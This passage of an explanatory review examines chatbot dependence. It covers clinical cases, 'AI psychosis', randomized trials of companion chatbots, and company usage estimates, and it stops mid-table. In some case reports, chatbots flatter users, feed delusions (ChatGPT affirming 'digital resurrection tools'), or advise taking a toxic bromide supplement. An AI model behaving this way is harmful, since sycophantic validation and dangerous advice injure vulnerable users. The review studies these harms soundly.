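A woman of about 20 in Venice is the first reported patient in Italy with a behavioural addiction to AI. According to CiberCuba's *Doctors warn* (2026), which draws on the Italian newspaper *Il Gazzettino*, she formed an exclusive relationship with a chatbot that gradually cut her off from family and friends until she talked only to it. The city's public addiction service is treating her. The article's headline describes her as "hospitalized", but the text mentions only care from that service. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, gives a similar account based on the same Italian report, so it is not independent confirmation.

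The case is still better attested than most news stories about chatbot addiction, because the head of the service, Laura Suardi, discussed it on the record. Suardi sees a problem once a person can no longer manage their chatbot use and has no other "frame of reference". Her description is close to two of the WHO's three features of gaming disorder, impaired control and the displacement of other activities. The published account omits details that another clinician would want, such as how long the problem had lasted, whether the patient had tried to stop, and whether she was depressed before she started using the chatbot.

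Suardi called the case "the tip of an iceberg", but one case does not show that there are many more. The service has about 4,000 patients, and only six other young adults are there for video games or smartphones. These low numbers do not show that the problem is rare either, because, as Suardi points out, people have always known the service as a place for drug users, and a lonely 20-year-old might never think of going there.

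More Italian services have since taken an interest. In July a report presented in the Chamber of Deputies recorded the first cases of chatbot dependence in public addiction services, according to Secolo d'Italia's *Dipendenza da chatbot, l'allarme degli psicologi italiani* (2026). These cases may well include the woman in Venice. Lopes (2026) reports in *Internet e AI come una droga, a Roma nuovo ambulatorio dipendenze* that the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome opened a clinic in September for young people dependent on the internet and AI. In October the addiction-service federation FeDerSerD warned about emotional dependence on chatbots, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. I giovani e l'amicizia con i chatbot* (2026). Referrals will probably rise after this much publicity, even if the number of people affected stays the same.

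### Is the chatbot use the disorder or a symptom?

A case description on the blog of JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, shows how hard this question can be to answer. The patient, "Sofia M.", may be a teaching example rather than a real person. She is 37 and sees a psychologist three weeks into her first episode of depression. She has been socially anxious for years, ruminates about whether people accept her, and constantly seeks reassurance. Without being asked, she describes in detail her five-month relationship with a chatbot, which she considers central to what has happened to her.

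Sofia's anxiety began long before she started using the chatbot, and her depression began afterwards. Her chatbot use could therefore be a result of the anxiety and a cause of the depression. It could also be unrelated to the depression, though Sofia thinks the two are linked.

Several familiar conditions can produce heavy chatbot use, and a clinician would look for different clues to each.

| Possible main problem | How the chatbot use might look | What would point to it |
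|---|---|---|
| Depression | Long nights of conversation by someone who has dropped most other activities | Low mood came first, and use falls as the mood lifts |
| Social anxiety | Talking to a chatbot in place of people who might judge | Use falls as the person becomes more comfortable in company |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Asking the same question again and again | Each question follows an unwanted, frightening thought, and the relief soon fades |
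| Maladaptive daydreaming | Endless storylines | Hours of fantasy before the first chatbot, and on days without one |
| Addiction | Any of these | The person keeps trying and failing to stop despite harm, even once the other problem has improved |

If a man asks ChatGPT forty times an evening whether a mole on his arm is cancer, treating him for chatbot addiction would leave the fear that makes him ask untreated. He looks addicted because he spends hours asking and has failed to keep his promises to stop, but he asked his wife before he had a chatbot and would go back to asking her if someone blocked the app.

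The last row of the table is the hardest to apply, because it may take months to find out what happens once a depression lifts. A patient can also have both conditions.

Vasiliu offers a provisional checklist for this situation but stresses that it does not define a disorder. It lists four features: loss of control over use, functional impairment, emotional reliance on the chatbot to manage mood or distress, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. The 50-year-old man clearly had functional impairment and seems to have relied on the chatbot emotionally, but Vasiliu's account doesn't establish that he had lost control over his use.

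Emotional reliance differs from the other criteria because, under the 2017 definition of behavioural addiction, coping is a reason against the label. Requiring emotional reliance would also exclude people who compulsively seek facts from a chatbot but feel nothing for it. Clinicians should ask about emotional reliance because the answer affects treatment, but there is little reason to require it for a diagnosis.

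### Addiction and "AI psychosis"

Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, often involving delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite evidence against them. "AI psychosis" is an informal name for delusions linked to chatbot use. It can occur without addiction, and addiction can occur without it, although news reports often discuss the two together. Someone with an addiction may be unable to stop using a chatbot despite knowing exactly what it is, while a person with psychosis may have used one intensively for less than a week.

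In *AI Psychosis*, an article in Singapore's *Straits Times*, Chong (2025) describes a patient of the second kind, an analytics consultant in his thirties who worked from home and had previously been well. After several sleepless nights of long exchanges with ChatGPT, he became deluded and went into hospital, where he told Chong, "with a hint of pride", that he might be the country's first case of ChatGPT-induced psychosis. Several nights is far short of the 12 months that the WHO normally requires for gaming disorder.

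*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of a woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself for her to find. She was 26, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*. During another sleepless night, she pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". Its replies included a warning that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but also a long list of his "digital footprints" and the claim that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life".

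The wording of those replies matters as evidence because psychotic episodes also happen for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) puts the number of chatbot users at more than a billion. If 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons, a billion users would have 200,000 such episodes a year, and some of those people will have been up all night with a chatbot just beforehand. The timing of an episode is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot caused it. A transcript in which the chatbot supplies material for the delusion is better evidence, although it cannot show that she would otherwise have stayed well.

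People have also had delusions about technology for a long time. *AI in Psychotherapy* lists radios that listen in, satellites that spy and implanted chips as examples, and notes that some people develop such beliefs without ever using the device. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot can answer questions about the delusion. PsyPost reports that a chatbot often acts as a "yes-man", whereas a friend or relative would probably push back.

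Some cases of psychosis involving a chatbot have a different cause. PsyPost also mentions a man who became psychotic from bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's advice to take a toxic substance as a health supplement. He needed treatment for poisoning, and his relationship with the chatbot had little to do with his psychosis.

### A model that joins the two

In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that an addiction-like habit can help bring on psychosis in a vulnerable person. Treuer, a psychiatrist in Budapest, also co-wrote a 2001 paper on whether internet addiction was a real psychiatric disorder.

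Their patient, a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history, was a perfectionist who avoided confrontation. She was unhappy in her marriage, looking after a two-year-old with repeated infections, and under pressure to return to a demanding job. About a year before she needed treatment, she began discussing her marriage with a chatbot. Over several months her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night. At first she felt better and felt understood, but she talked to her husband less and they argued more.

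Then she noticed that the chatbot's replies were uncannily like what she wished her husband would say, and she decided that he was secretly writing them. She grew more certain of this, and eventually she also believed that she was under surveillance and that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them.

Treuer and Incze's explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. A stressed or lonely person finds that a chatbot brings relief, without the friction of talking to another human.
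2. The relief rewards the behaviour, so the hours increase, as they do in other behavioural addictions.
3. Late nights cost the person sleep, which makes it harder to control emotions and revise mistaken beliefs.
4. The person sees less of other people, who might have questioned an odd idea.
5. The chatbot's agreeable replies make the idea seem more convincing, and it becomes fixed.

They find behavioural addiction a useful comparison because the process needs no drug. They do not claim that the case proves any of this. They acknowledge that someone in the early stages of psychosis may seek out a chatbot, in which case the heavy use would be a symptom. The illness and the chatbot use could also affect each other, with the chatbot shaping what a person's delusions are about without having caused the illness.

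The later steps fit this patient better than the second. Her hours of use rose and her work declined, but Treuer and Incze describe no attempt to cut down, and she did not at first think anything was wrong. Their report shows heavy use with serious consequences, which is not quite the same as loss of control. The rest of the model does not depend on addiction either. A few sleepless nights were enough for the man in Singapore, and a new parent who is awake anyway could reach the third step without compulsion. Clinicians who looked only for addiction would miss some people at risk of psychosis.

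### What clinicians are advised to ask

The Psychiatric Times commentary, one of the more alarmed pieces on the subject, likens AI companies to drug cartels and calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". Nobody could have known that when chatbots had been in wide use for three years, and several of the teenagers on Reddit lost interest in them. The commentary still considers it "far too early" to add chatbot addiction, or chatbot-induced psychosis, mania or eating disorder, to the diagnostic manuals, because so few systematic studies exist.

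It recommends that clinicians consider chatbots in differential diagnosis, the process of listing possible explanations for a patient's symptoms and ruling them out one by one. It also advises against chatbot therapy or companionship for anyone under 18, and describes both as dangerous for adults with severe mental illness or an existing addiction.

Treuer and Incze suggest more specific questions, such as how long the person spends with the chatbot, what it means to them emotionally, how it affects their sleep, whether it has replaced contact with people, and whether they have developed unusual beliefs about technology. They recommend a non-judgemental manner because many people get real support from chatbots. People who expect a lecture are also unlikely to mention a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

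Their list works well for spotting psychosis, but it omits the most important question for addiction, whether the person has tried to cut down and failed. Suardi's remark suggests that clinicians could also easily ask patients who else they talk to.

### Treatment

Vasiliu searched the literature up to January 2026 and found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use. He suggests borrowing treatments for social media and internet addiction, including cognitive behavioural therapy (which helps people change the thoughts and habits that sustain a problem), mindfulness training, education about the risks, and boundaries set by parents. These are sensible places to start, but he has no trials in chatbot users to support them.

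The clinicians who reported cases took quite different approaches. The 50-year-old man kept using ChatGPT but changed the characters. The software developer used the chatbot less while she received antipsychotic medication, psychotherapy, help to restore her sleep and an explanation of how AI works. Her symptoms gradually went away over some weeks, but because these changes happened together, nobody can tell how much the reduced chatbot use contributed. For other patients whose use has become a problem, Treuer and Incze suggest reducing it gradually, as in other behavioural addictions.

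In Venice, Suardi warns that limits on devices, such as those a parent might set, are not enough. The service uses psychologists and psychiatrists and involves the patient's family. This makes sense for someone whose only conversation partner is a chatbot, because taking it away would leave her with nobody to talk to. Suardi describes being ignored by friends as "a deep pain", which an app timer will not relieve.

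Many people who want to stop never see a clinician and rely on advice from other users, such as the suggestions to find substitutes and make new friends that Shen and colleagues found on Reddit. Researchers could test some of this advice cheaply. They could recruit people who have repeatedly failed to cut down and randomly assign them to delete the app, keep it but drop the romance (as the 50-year-old man did), or wait three months for help. Interviewers who did not know which group each person was in could then check the participants' sleep, work and friendships. The waiting group is essential because some people will recover without treatment. Researchers should first screen out anyone with signs of psychosis and offer them treatment straight away.

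## Controlled experiments with chatbot users

Most surveys leave it unclear whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Experimenters can address this by randomly assigning which chatbot people use, or whether they use one at all. Earlier loneliness can't affect who is put in which group, so if large groups end up clearly different, the chatbot is the likely reason.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

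The MIT Media Lab ran the best-known of these experiments with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least a few minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

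The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, light users seemed less lonely and less dependent with a voice than with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but also less dependent. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of either the mode or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

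The trial could easily have missed a small effect of voice. If the groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each mode, enough for about a four in five chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). A large effect is unlikely, at least in people who chat for a few minutes a day.

People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and to report more dependence and problematic use, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. This finding remained after the revision and got most of the attention. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so this part of the trial is observational, like a survey.

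Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, which helps with differences that existed on the first day but not with changes that happened later. For example, if a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he might become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT for forty minutes a night instead of five. By the end of the month he would be among the heaviest users and among the loneliest, but the breakup would have caused both. Adjusting for his starting score would not correct for this, because he was content when he filled in the first questionnaire.

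Fang told reporters the team was wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT for a month was better or worse than not using it. OpenAI says the aim was to learn how particular features and types of use affect people. It published a separate analysis of real conversations alongside the trial.

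### Assigning the chatbot use itself

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik randomly assigned French adults to two groups. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, describes a representative sample of the French population and dates the trial to January and February 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reports 12,365 participants in the *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

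The people who talked to a chatbot enjoyed it, but compared with the control group they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested to *Fortune* that some AI conversations might prolong rumination and leave a person "slightly less inclined to go out".

This is much better evidence of harm than the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT trial, because the man with the breakup would have been equally likely to be assigned to either group. But the harm may still have been small, since a trial with more than 12,000 people can detect a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which hardly anyone would notice in their own life. A few people could also have been seriously harmed even if the average change was small.

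It is also unclear which part of the task did the harm. The chatbot group discussed their personal lives every day for a month, and the control group did not. Having to find a personal topic every evening may make people dwell on what is missing from their lives, whether they tell a chatbot or a diary. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who already believed that chatbots isolate people may have answered in line with that belief, although this explains the feelings of loneliness better than the solitary meals.

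A smaller trial did include a diary. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students either messaged a supportive chatbot called Sam, messaged a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a short diary entry. PsyPost reports that both messaging groups sent and received an average of eight to ten messages a day. Loneliness fell among the students who messaged another student, but not among those who messaged Sam.

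The researchers had programmed Sam to listen actively, validate emotions and express care without judging, which are the advantages people usually credit to companion chatbots. The human partners had no such instructions, but each was a real person the participant might see at the same lecture. The trial shows that the chatbot was a poor substitute for human company. This is a weaker result than the French one, because the chatbot failed to relieve loneliness but wasn't shown to cause it.

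In an earlier trial with 120 severely lonely college students, by contrast, regular use of Replika reduced loneliness compared with a control group, according to a PsyPost article on the app. The students followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. This was closer to a guided self-help course than to how most people use a companion app, so the plan may explain part of the reduction.

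The results may also differ because the trials studied different kinds of people. A severely lonely student has little social contact to give up, whereas an ordinary French adult who spends half an hour with a chatbot may be skipping a phone call to a sister. If so, the same app could help the student and harm the adult. None of the three trials can test this alone, but Fréget and colleagues could check whether the participants who were loneliest at the start were harmed less.

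### Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most relevant to addiction. A team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census population. The participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4 per cent did so daily.

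The researchers made five versions of the same chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They could have written different instructions for each, but a user can often talk a chatbot out of its instructions. Instead, they altered its internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the team found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They then added a multiple of it:

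altered state = original state + λ × relationship direction

When λ is 0, the chatbot behaves normally. At +1 it jokes, describes feelings and experiences it has supposedly had, and shows an interest in the user as a friend would. At −1 it avoids all this. The researchers treated λ as a dose and randomly assigned each participant one value for the whole month. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal and emotional subjects or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier sessions.

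The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). All the scores run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
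| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points at the end, allowing for the starting score | Measured only at the start and the end |

Enjoyment of the warm chatbots therefore declined while some signs of attachment grew, and people slowly came to like the cold versions more. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout, so enjoyment of the warm ones fell because the novelty of their friendliness wore off, not because their answers got worse.

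### Why wanting and liking can separate

Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together. Someone who tires of a board game plays it less, and this keeps most hobbies within limits without willpower. In addiction, a person can want something without liking it. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette that she expects to taste unpleasant.

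The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed the distinction between wanting and liking partly through experiments on rats. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped looking for food but still liked sugar, making the facial movements that normally go with pleasure when researchers put it in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson proposed that repeated drug use can increase wanting by making the brain more sensitive to reminders of the drug, even as the pleasure stays the same or fades.

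The distinction between enjoying a chatbot and feeling pulled towards it could help researchers tell addiction from enthusiasm. Enthusiasm is a poor explanation if a woman who thinks about her chatbot all day enjoys it less every month but feels a stronger pull towards it.

It is less clear that the British trial measured wanting in this sense, because its main measure was how sad people felt when their conversations ended. People can be sad at the end of a holiday that they enjoyed less in the second week than the first, without being addicted to it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and it occurred in every group. The wish for future AI companionship is closer to wanting, and it is harder to dismiss, because the researchers found no such effect in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once.

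They also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

- 45.2 per cent came to like the chatbot more and want it more.
- 18.1 per cent came to like it less and want it less.
- 13.8 per cent liked it more without wanting it more.
- 23.0 per cent wanted it more despite liking it less, which the team calls a signal of "dependency formation".

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which 23.4 per cent of participants showed this last pattern, was very probably the same trial. Neither figure measures the share of people becoming addicted. If everyone's scores only varied at random from week to week, about a quarter of participants would still fall into each category, since each of the two trends is as likely to go up as down.

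The difference between groups is more informative, because random fluctuations would affect warm and cold chatbots alike. The team estimates that one additional person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The evidence for this is thin, because they used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and a standard two-sided test would put the result at the edge of significance. The estimate for a warm chatbot combined with emotional conversations is one in 11, and it has much stronger statistical support. This combination is the closest to how people use Replika or Character.AI.

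Enjoyment, sadness at parting and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with drugs and gambling, where a larger dose usually brings more dependence. The comparison is loose, because their dose was a style of conversation and everyone spent about the same time chatting. A drinker may dislike very sweet cocktails and still be dependent on alcohol. The result is still worrying for companies, because the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, fairly near the peak.

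The warm chatbots made people feel a little better straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's warmth. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The French participants were also discussing their personal lives when they became lonelier. The two trials differ in too many ways to prove that personal conversation causes the harm, but it is a more likely cause than friendliness alone.

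### How much money would it take to give up AI?

A different kind of experiment asks people to choose between AI and money. Addiction researchers first used this method with drugs, to measure how strongly something attracts a person compared with an alternative, which they call its relative reinforcing value. Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, tried it, using only hypothetical choices, with 420 university students in Bogotá who often used AI.

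The researchers offered rising sums for going without AI. Suppose Andrea, an invented student, faces the list for one week:

| Money offered for a week without AI | Andrea's choice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 pesos (about US$2.41) | Keep using AI |
| 25,000 pesos | Keep using AI |
| 50,000 pesos | Take the money |
| 75,000 pesos | Take the money |
| 100,000 pesos (about US$24.12) | Take the money |

Her crossover point, the sum at which she switches, is 50,000 pesos. A higher crossover point normally means the person values the activity more. In *Social media sites users' choice between utilitarian and informational reinforcers*, an earlier study by the same group, once participants chose the money, they had to keep choosing it for the rest of the list, so each person had a single crossover point.

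Offering people money to give up a chatbot measures how much they value it but not why, so a useful tool can score highly without being addictive. Andrea might refuse 25,000 pesos to go a week without her chatbot because she cannot bear to, or because her thesis is due on Friday. A cyclist might refuse the same sum to give up her bicycle if the bus to work cost more. Researchers could learn more by repeating the offer after Andrea submits her thesis, or by asking her to give up only late-night conversations and keep the help with her footnotes.

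The method can also miss an addiction. Hanna, the invented paralegal who has deleted her companion app four times, might gladly accept the first offer because she wants a reason to stop. She would then have the lowest possible crossover point. She might reinstall the app a few days later, but a hypothetical choice doesn't test whether she can stay off it.

The Bogotá students answered six such lists, covering one, two or four weeks without AI, with the money arriving either at once or after three months. These were their average crossover points:

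| Time without AI | Money paid at once | Money paid after three months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3,476 pesos | 2,405 pesos |
| Two weeks | 2,381 pesos | 2,119 pesos |
| Four weeks | 1,667 pesos | 1,595 pesos |

These figures are odd in two ways. Every average is far below 10,000 pesos, the smallest sum on offer, and students apparently wanted less money for giving up AI for longer. People in earlier studies of social media wanted more for longer breaks, as one would expect. Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues suggest that students value AI mainly for its immediate usefulness, so a distant week without it seems unimportant.

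A simpler explanation may be that every student scored either 0 or 10,000 pesos, which would produce exactly the six averages and the spread of scores around each. With immediate payment, 146 of the 420 students would have scored 10,000 for one week and only 70 for four weeks. If a score of 10,000 means that a student accepted the first offer, about US$2.41, the strange pattern makes sense, because fewer students would give up AI for four weeks than for one at that price, and fewer would agree if they had to wait for the money. The higher averages would then come from the students who cared least about AI, which is the opposite of the researchers' interpretation.

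The published summary is not enough to prove that this is what happened. If it is, the study shows only that about two-thirds of frequent users thought a week of AI was worth more than US$2.41, which is unsurprising for a tool that many of them use to study. Isbulan and colleagues cite the study as showing that AI had a higher reinforcing value than money "under certain conditions", but the figures do not clearly support that.

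The crossover points also had almost no correlation with the students' scores on a dependence questionnaire (−0.10 to −0.01). Average dependence was low, at 64 on a scale from 32 to 160. The students who used AI for four hours or more a day, many of whom were probably just working, did not score significantly higher than those who used it for less than an hour.

### Impaired control, craving and withdrawal

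These trials directly tested for only one of the signs a clinician would look for, harm, and the French experiment gives the clearest result. None tested for impaired control. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk to the chatbot every weekday, and Fréget and colleagues asked them to do so every day, so a participant who kept going back was following instructions.

To test whether people can control their chatbot use, researchers would need participants who are trying to cut down. They could ask frequent users to set their own nightly limit, then pay a randomly chosen half of them for each night they kept to it. Someone who repeatedly exceeds their own limit, and misses a payment each time, shows something close to the impaired control in the WHO's definition of gaming disorder. Keeping to the limit when paid would be less conclusive, because payment also helps some people with drug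 addictions abstain. The person may still have a problem when the payments stop.

Craving is an urge in the moment, and the trials did not measure it that way. In the British trial, the wish for future companionship was a considered answer to a questionnaire. Researchers studying drugs or gambling often show people a reminder, such as a picture of a syringe or a roulette wheel, and ask how strong the urge is or record brain activity. Chatbot researchers could play the notification sound of a person's own companion app at some moments and that of a weather app at others. A stronger urge after the companion app's sound would be some evidence of craving, particularly in people who say they no longer enjoy the app.

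Brain research has so far compared groups of AI users rather than tested whether they crave chatbots. Montag and Becker cite a 2026 preprint, *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*, as evidence that brain structure differs between people who use AI for practical tasks and people who use it for emotional support. Such a difference cannot show that anyone craves a chatbot. It might predate chatbot use, or reflect depression or anxiety.

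The closest thing to a test of withdrawal came on the last day of the British trial, when participants could finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44 per cent who said goodbye reported much more sadness at parting than those who left at once, with average scores of 65.6 and 35.9. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, but the researchers had not assigned people to these two groups at random.

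A goodbye is weak evidence of withdrawal, since many people also say please and thank you to chatbots. The warm chatbots did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. People who had spent the month with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and nearly 16 per cent of those who said goodbye felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Perhaps they disliked getting a cold reply to a polite message.

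In the MIT and OpenAI research, the heaviest tenth of users were almost three times as likely as others to say they would feel distressed if ChatGPT were unavailable, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. But people are not always good at predicting how they will feel, and some of these users may simply need ChatGPT for work.

None of these trials asked heavy chatbot users to stop, which would be the direct test for withdrawal. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to go two weeks without their companion chatbot or without something else they enjoy every day, such as a favourite television series. Both groups would report their mood, sleep and urges each evening. If the chatbot users became much more irritable and restless than the other group, then recovered within days without finding new company, withdrawal would be a reasonable description. Loneliness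 would better explain their low mood if it lasted until they had somebody to talk to.

Such a trial would need careful screening. Doug Kitchen, the solar farm operator in Alberta, believes that a chatbot kept him from taking his own life, and no researcher should take a chatbot away from someone like him as an experiment. An ethical trial may therefore have to exclude the people whose withdrawal would be most informative.

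## Usage records and sudden loss of access

Companies sometimes take a chatbot away from its heavy users, which no experimenter has done. They also keep records of what people type, so they can see behaviour that someone might forget or hide in a questionnaire.

### Three million ChatGPT conversations

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million real conversations. OpenAI published the study alongside its randomised trial with MIT. Phang's team focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected voice to bring out more emotion than text. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added any new ones to a group of "power users". They compared this group with voice users picked at random.

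To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. A language model answered yes-or-no questions about each transcript, starting with five broad ones on loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. A "yes" to any of these led to related narrower questions, such as whether the user expressed affection or whether ChatGPT used a pet name like "honey". This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion, but after a mistaken "no" at the first step, the program may skip the narrower questions.

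The team looked closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. On most of the questions, the answer was "yes" for fewer than 1 per cent of the typical power user's conversations, or for none. For the top tenth of these users the answer was regularly "yes", and for a few it was "yes" in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would therefore hide the people of most interest to clinicians.

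Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for up to three months. For most of them, the share of conversations with emotional content stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small minority. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavy use usually leads to something worse. However, people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and people selected at a peak often return to more typical use anyway. Where emotional use did rise, the team could not tell whether the chatbot or some event in the person's life caused it.

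The team tested each question on only a small set of examples. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users and found that people who considered ChatGPT a friend got more "yes" answers. The method therefore picks up something real about how people relate to ChatGPT, but this finding doesn't show that it detects addiction.

### From 0.15 per cent to a number of people

The most quoted company figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. It estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which gives:

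0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The result depends on the date of the user total. Phang and colleagues put the total at 400 million for February 2025, which would halve the result. The headline of TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) comes from another OpenAI estimate, that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* refers to "potentially millions" of users whose conversations show emotional reliance, which is too high for a single week.

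Over a year, the total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people show attachment every week, to more than 60 million, if they are all different people each week. As with the Chinese adolescents, it matters for a diagnosis whether the same people are affected each time, and OpenAI could check this in its own records.

The estimate also depends on how often the automatic system makes mistakes. OpenAI says that to catch a useful share of rare cases it has to accept some false alarms, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose the system wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 users who have no unusual attachment, and misses half of those who do. If 800,000 people are truly attached:

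- The system correctly flags 400,000 of them.
- It wrongly flags about 800,000 other people.
- In total it flags 1.2 million, which is 0.15 per cent of users.

In this example, the published figure is only one and a half times the true number, yet two-thirds of the people flagged were flagged wrongly. An estimate can therefore help judge the scale of a problem even if the same system would be very poor at picking out individuals for treatment.

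The program also has more chances to wrongly flag heavy users, because they send more messages. If it has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any one message, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one such error in a conversation of 100 messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Phang and colleagues warn of this bias in long conversations, and in their main analysis they had the program classify each conversation as a whole. But errors can still add up for someone who has dozens of conversations in a week, which would make heavy use look more closely tied to attachment than it is.

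Even so, OpenAI's system flags only 0.15 per cent of users, so it can't be wrongly flagging more than that. The questionnaires discussed earlier could easily flag 10 per cent by mistake. Unless the system misses most cases, the kind of attachment it looks for is rare among ChatGPT users in any one week. It may not be rare among users of Replika or Character.AI, which many people use specifically for company.

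### Why attachment in a conversation is not a diagnosis

OpenAI's category is meant for people who may be so absorbed in ChatGPT that their relationships, health or duties suffer, not for everyone who thanks it or calls it a friend. That comes close to two of the WHO's features of gaming disorder, the activity taking priority and continuing despite harm. But the system's assessment is based only on what people write.

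Hanna, the invented paralegal, might never tell the sea captain about her written warning, and a program could classify their love scenes either as her own feelings or as fiction. It might flag Doug Kitchen, who calls a chatbot his best friend but reports no harm. It would probably not count someone who feels no attachment but stays up until four asking factual questions.

Some of the best evidence of lost control would be in account records rather than conversations. A company may well be able to see that a person has deleted its app four times and come back within days each time. The number of users who do this, or who repeatedly override their own time limits, would be more relevant to a diagnosis than a count of affectionate messages.

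Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a scale that measures dependence more directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a person at the most severe level as unable to function without the AI and extremely distressed when it is unavailable. The person may know that the pattern is bad and still be unable to stop, which is much closer to addiction than attachment is.

The scale still has weaknesses as a guide to illness. Saying "I'm addicted" is a sign of the top level, but 41 per cent of the self-described addicts' entries in the Reddit study reported no identifiable symptom. One example for that level is a person with depression who had used the AI daily for four months and felt "panicked" and "lost" during an outage. The person could still manage basic daily life, which fits poorly with being unable to function.

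### Replika's change in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for all users without warning, and chatbots that had flirted with users the day before began replying "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change.

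| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
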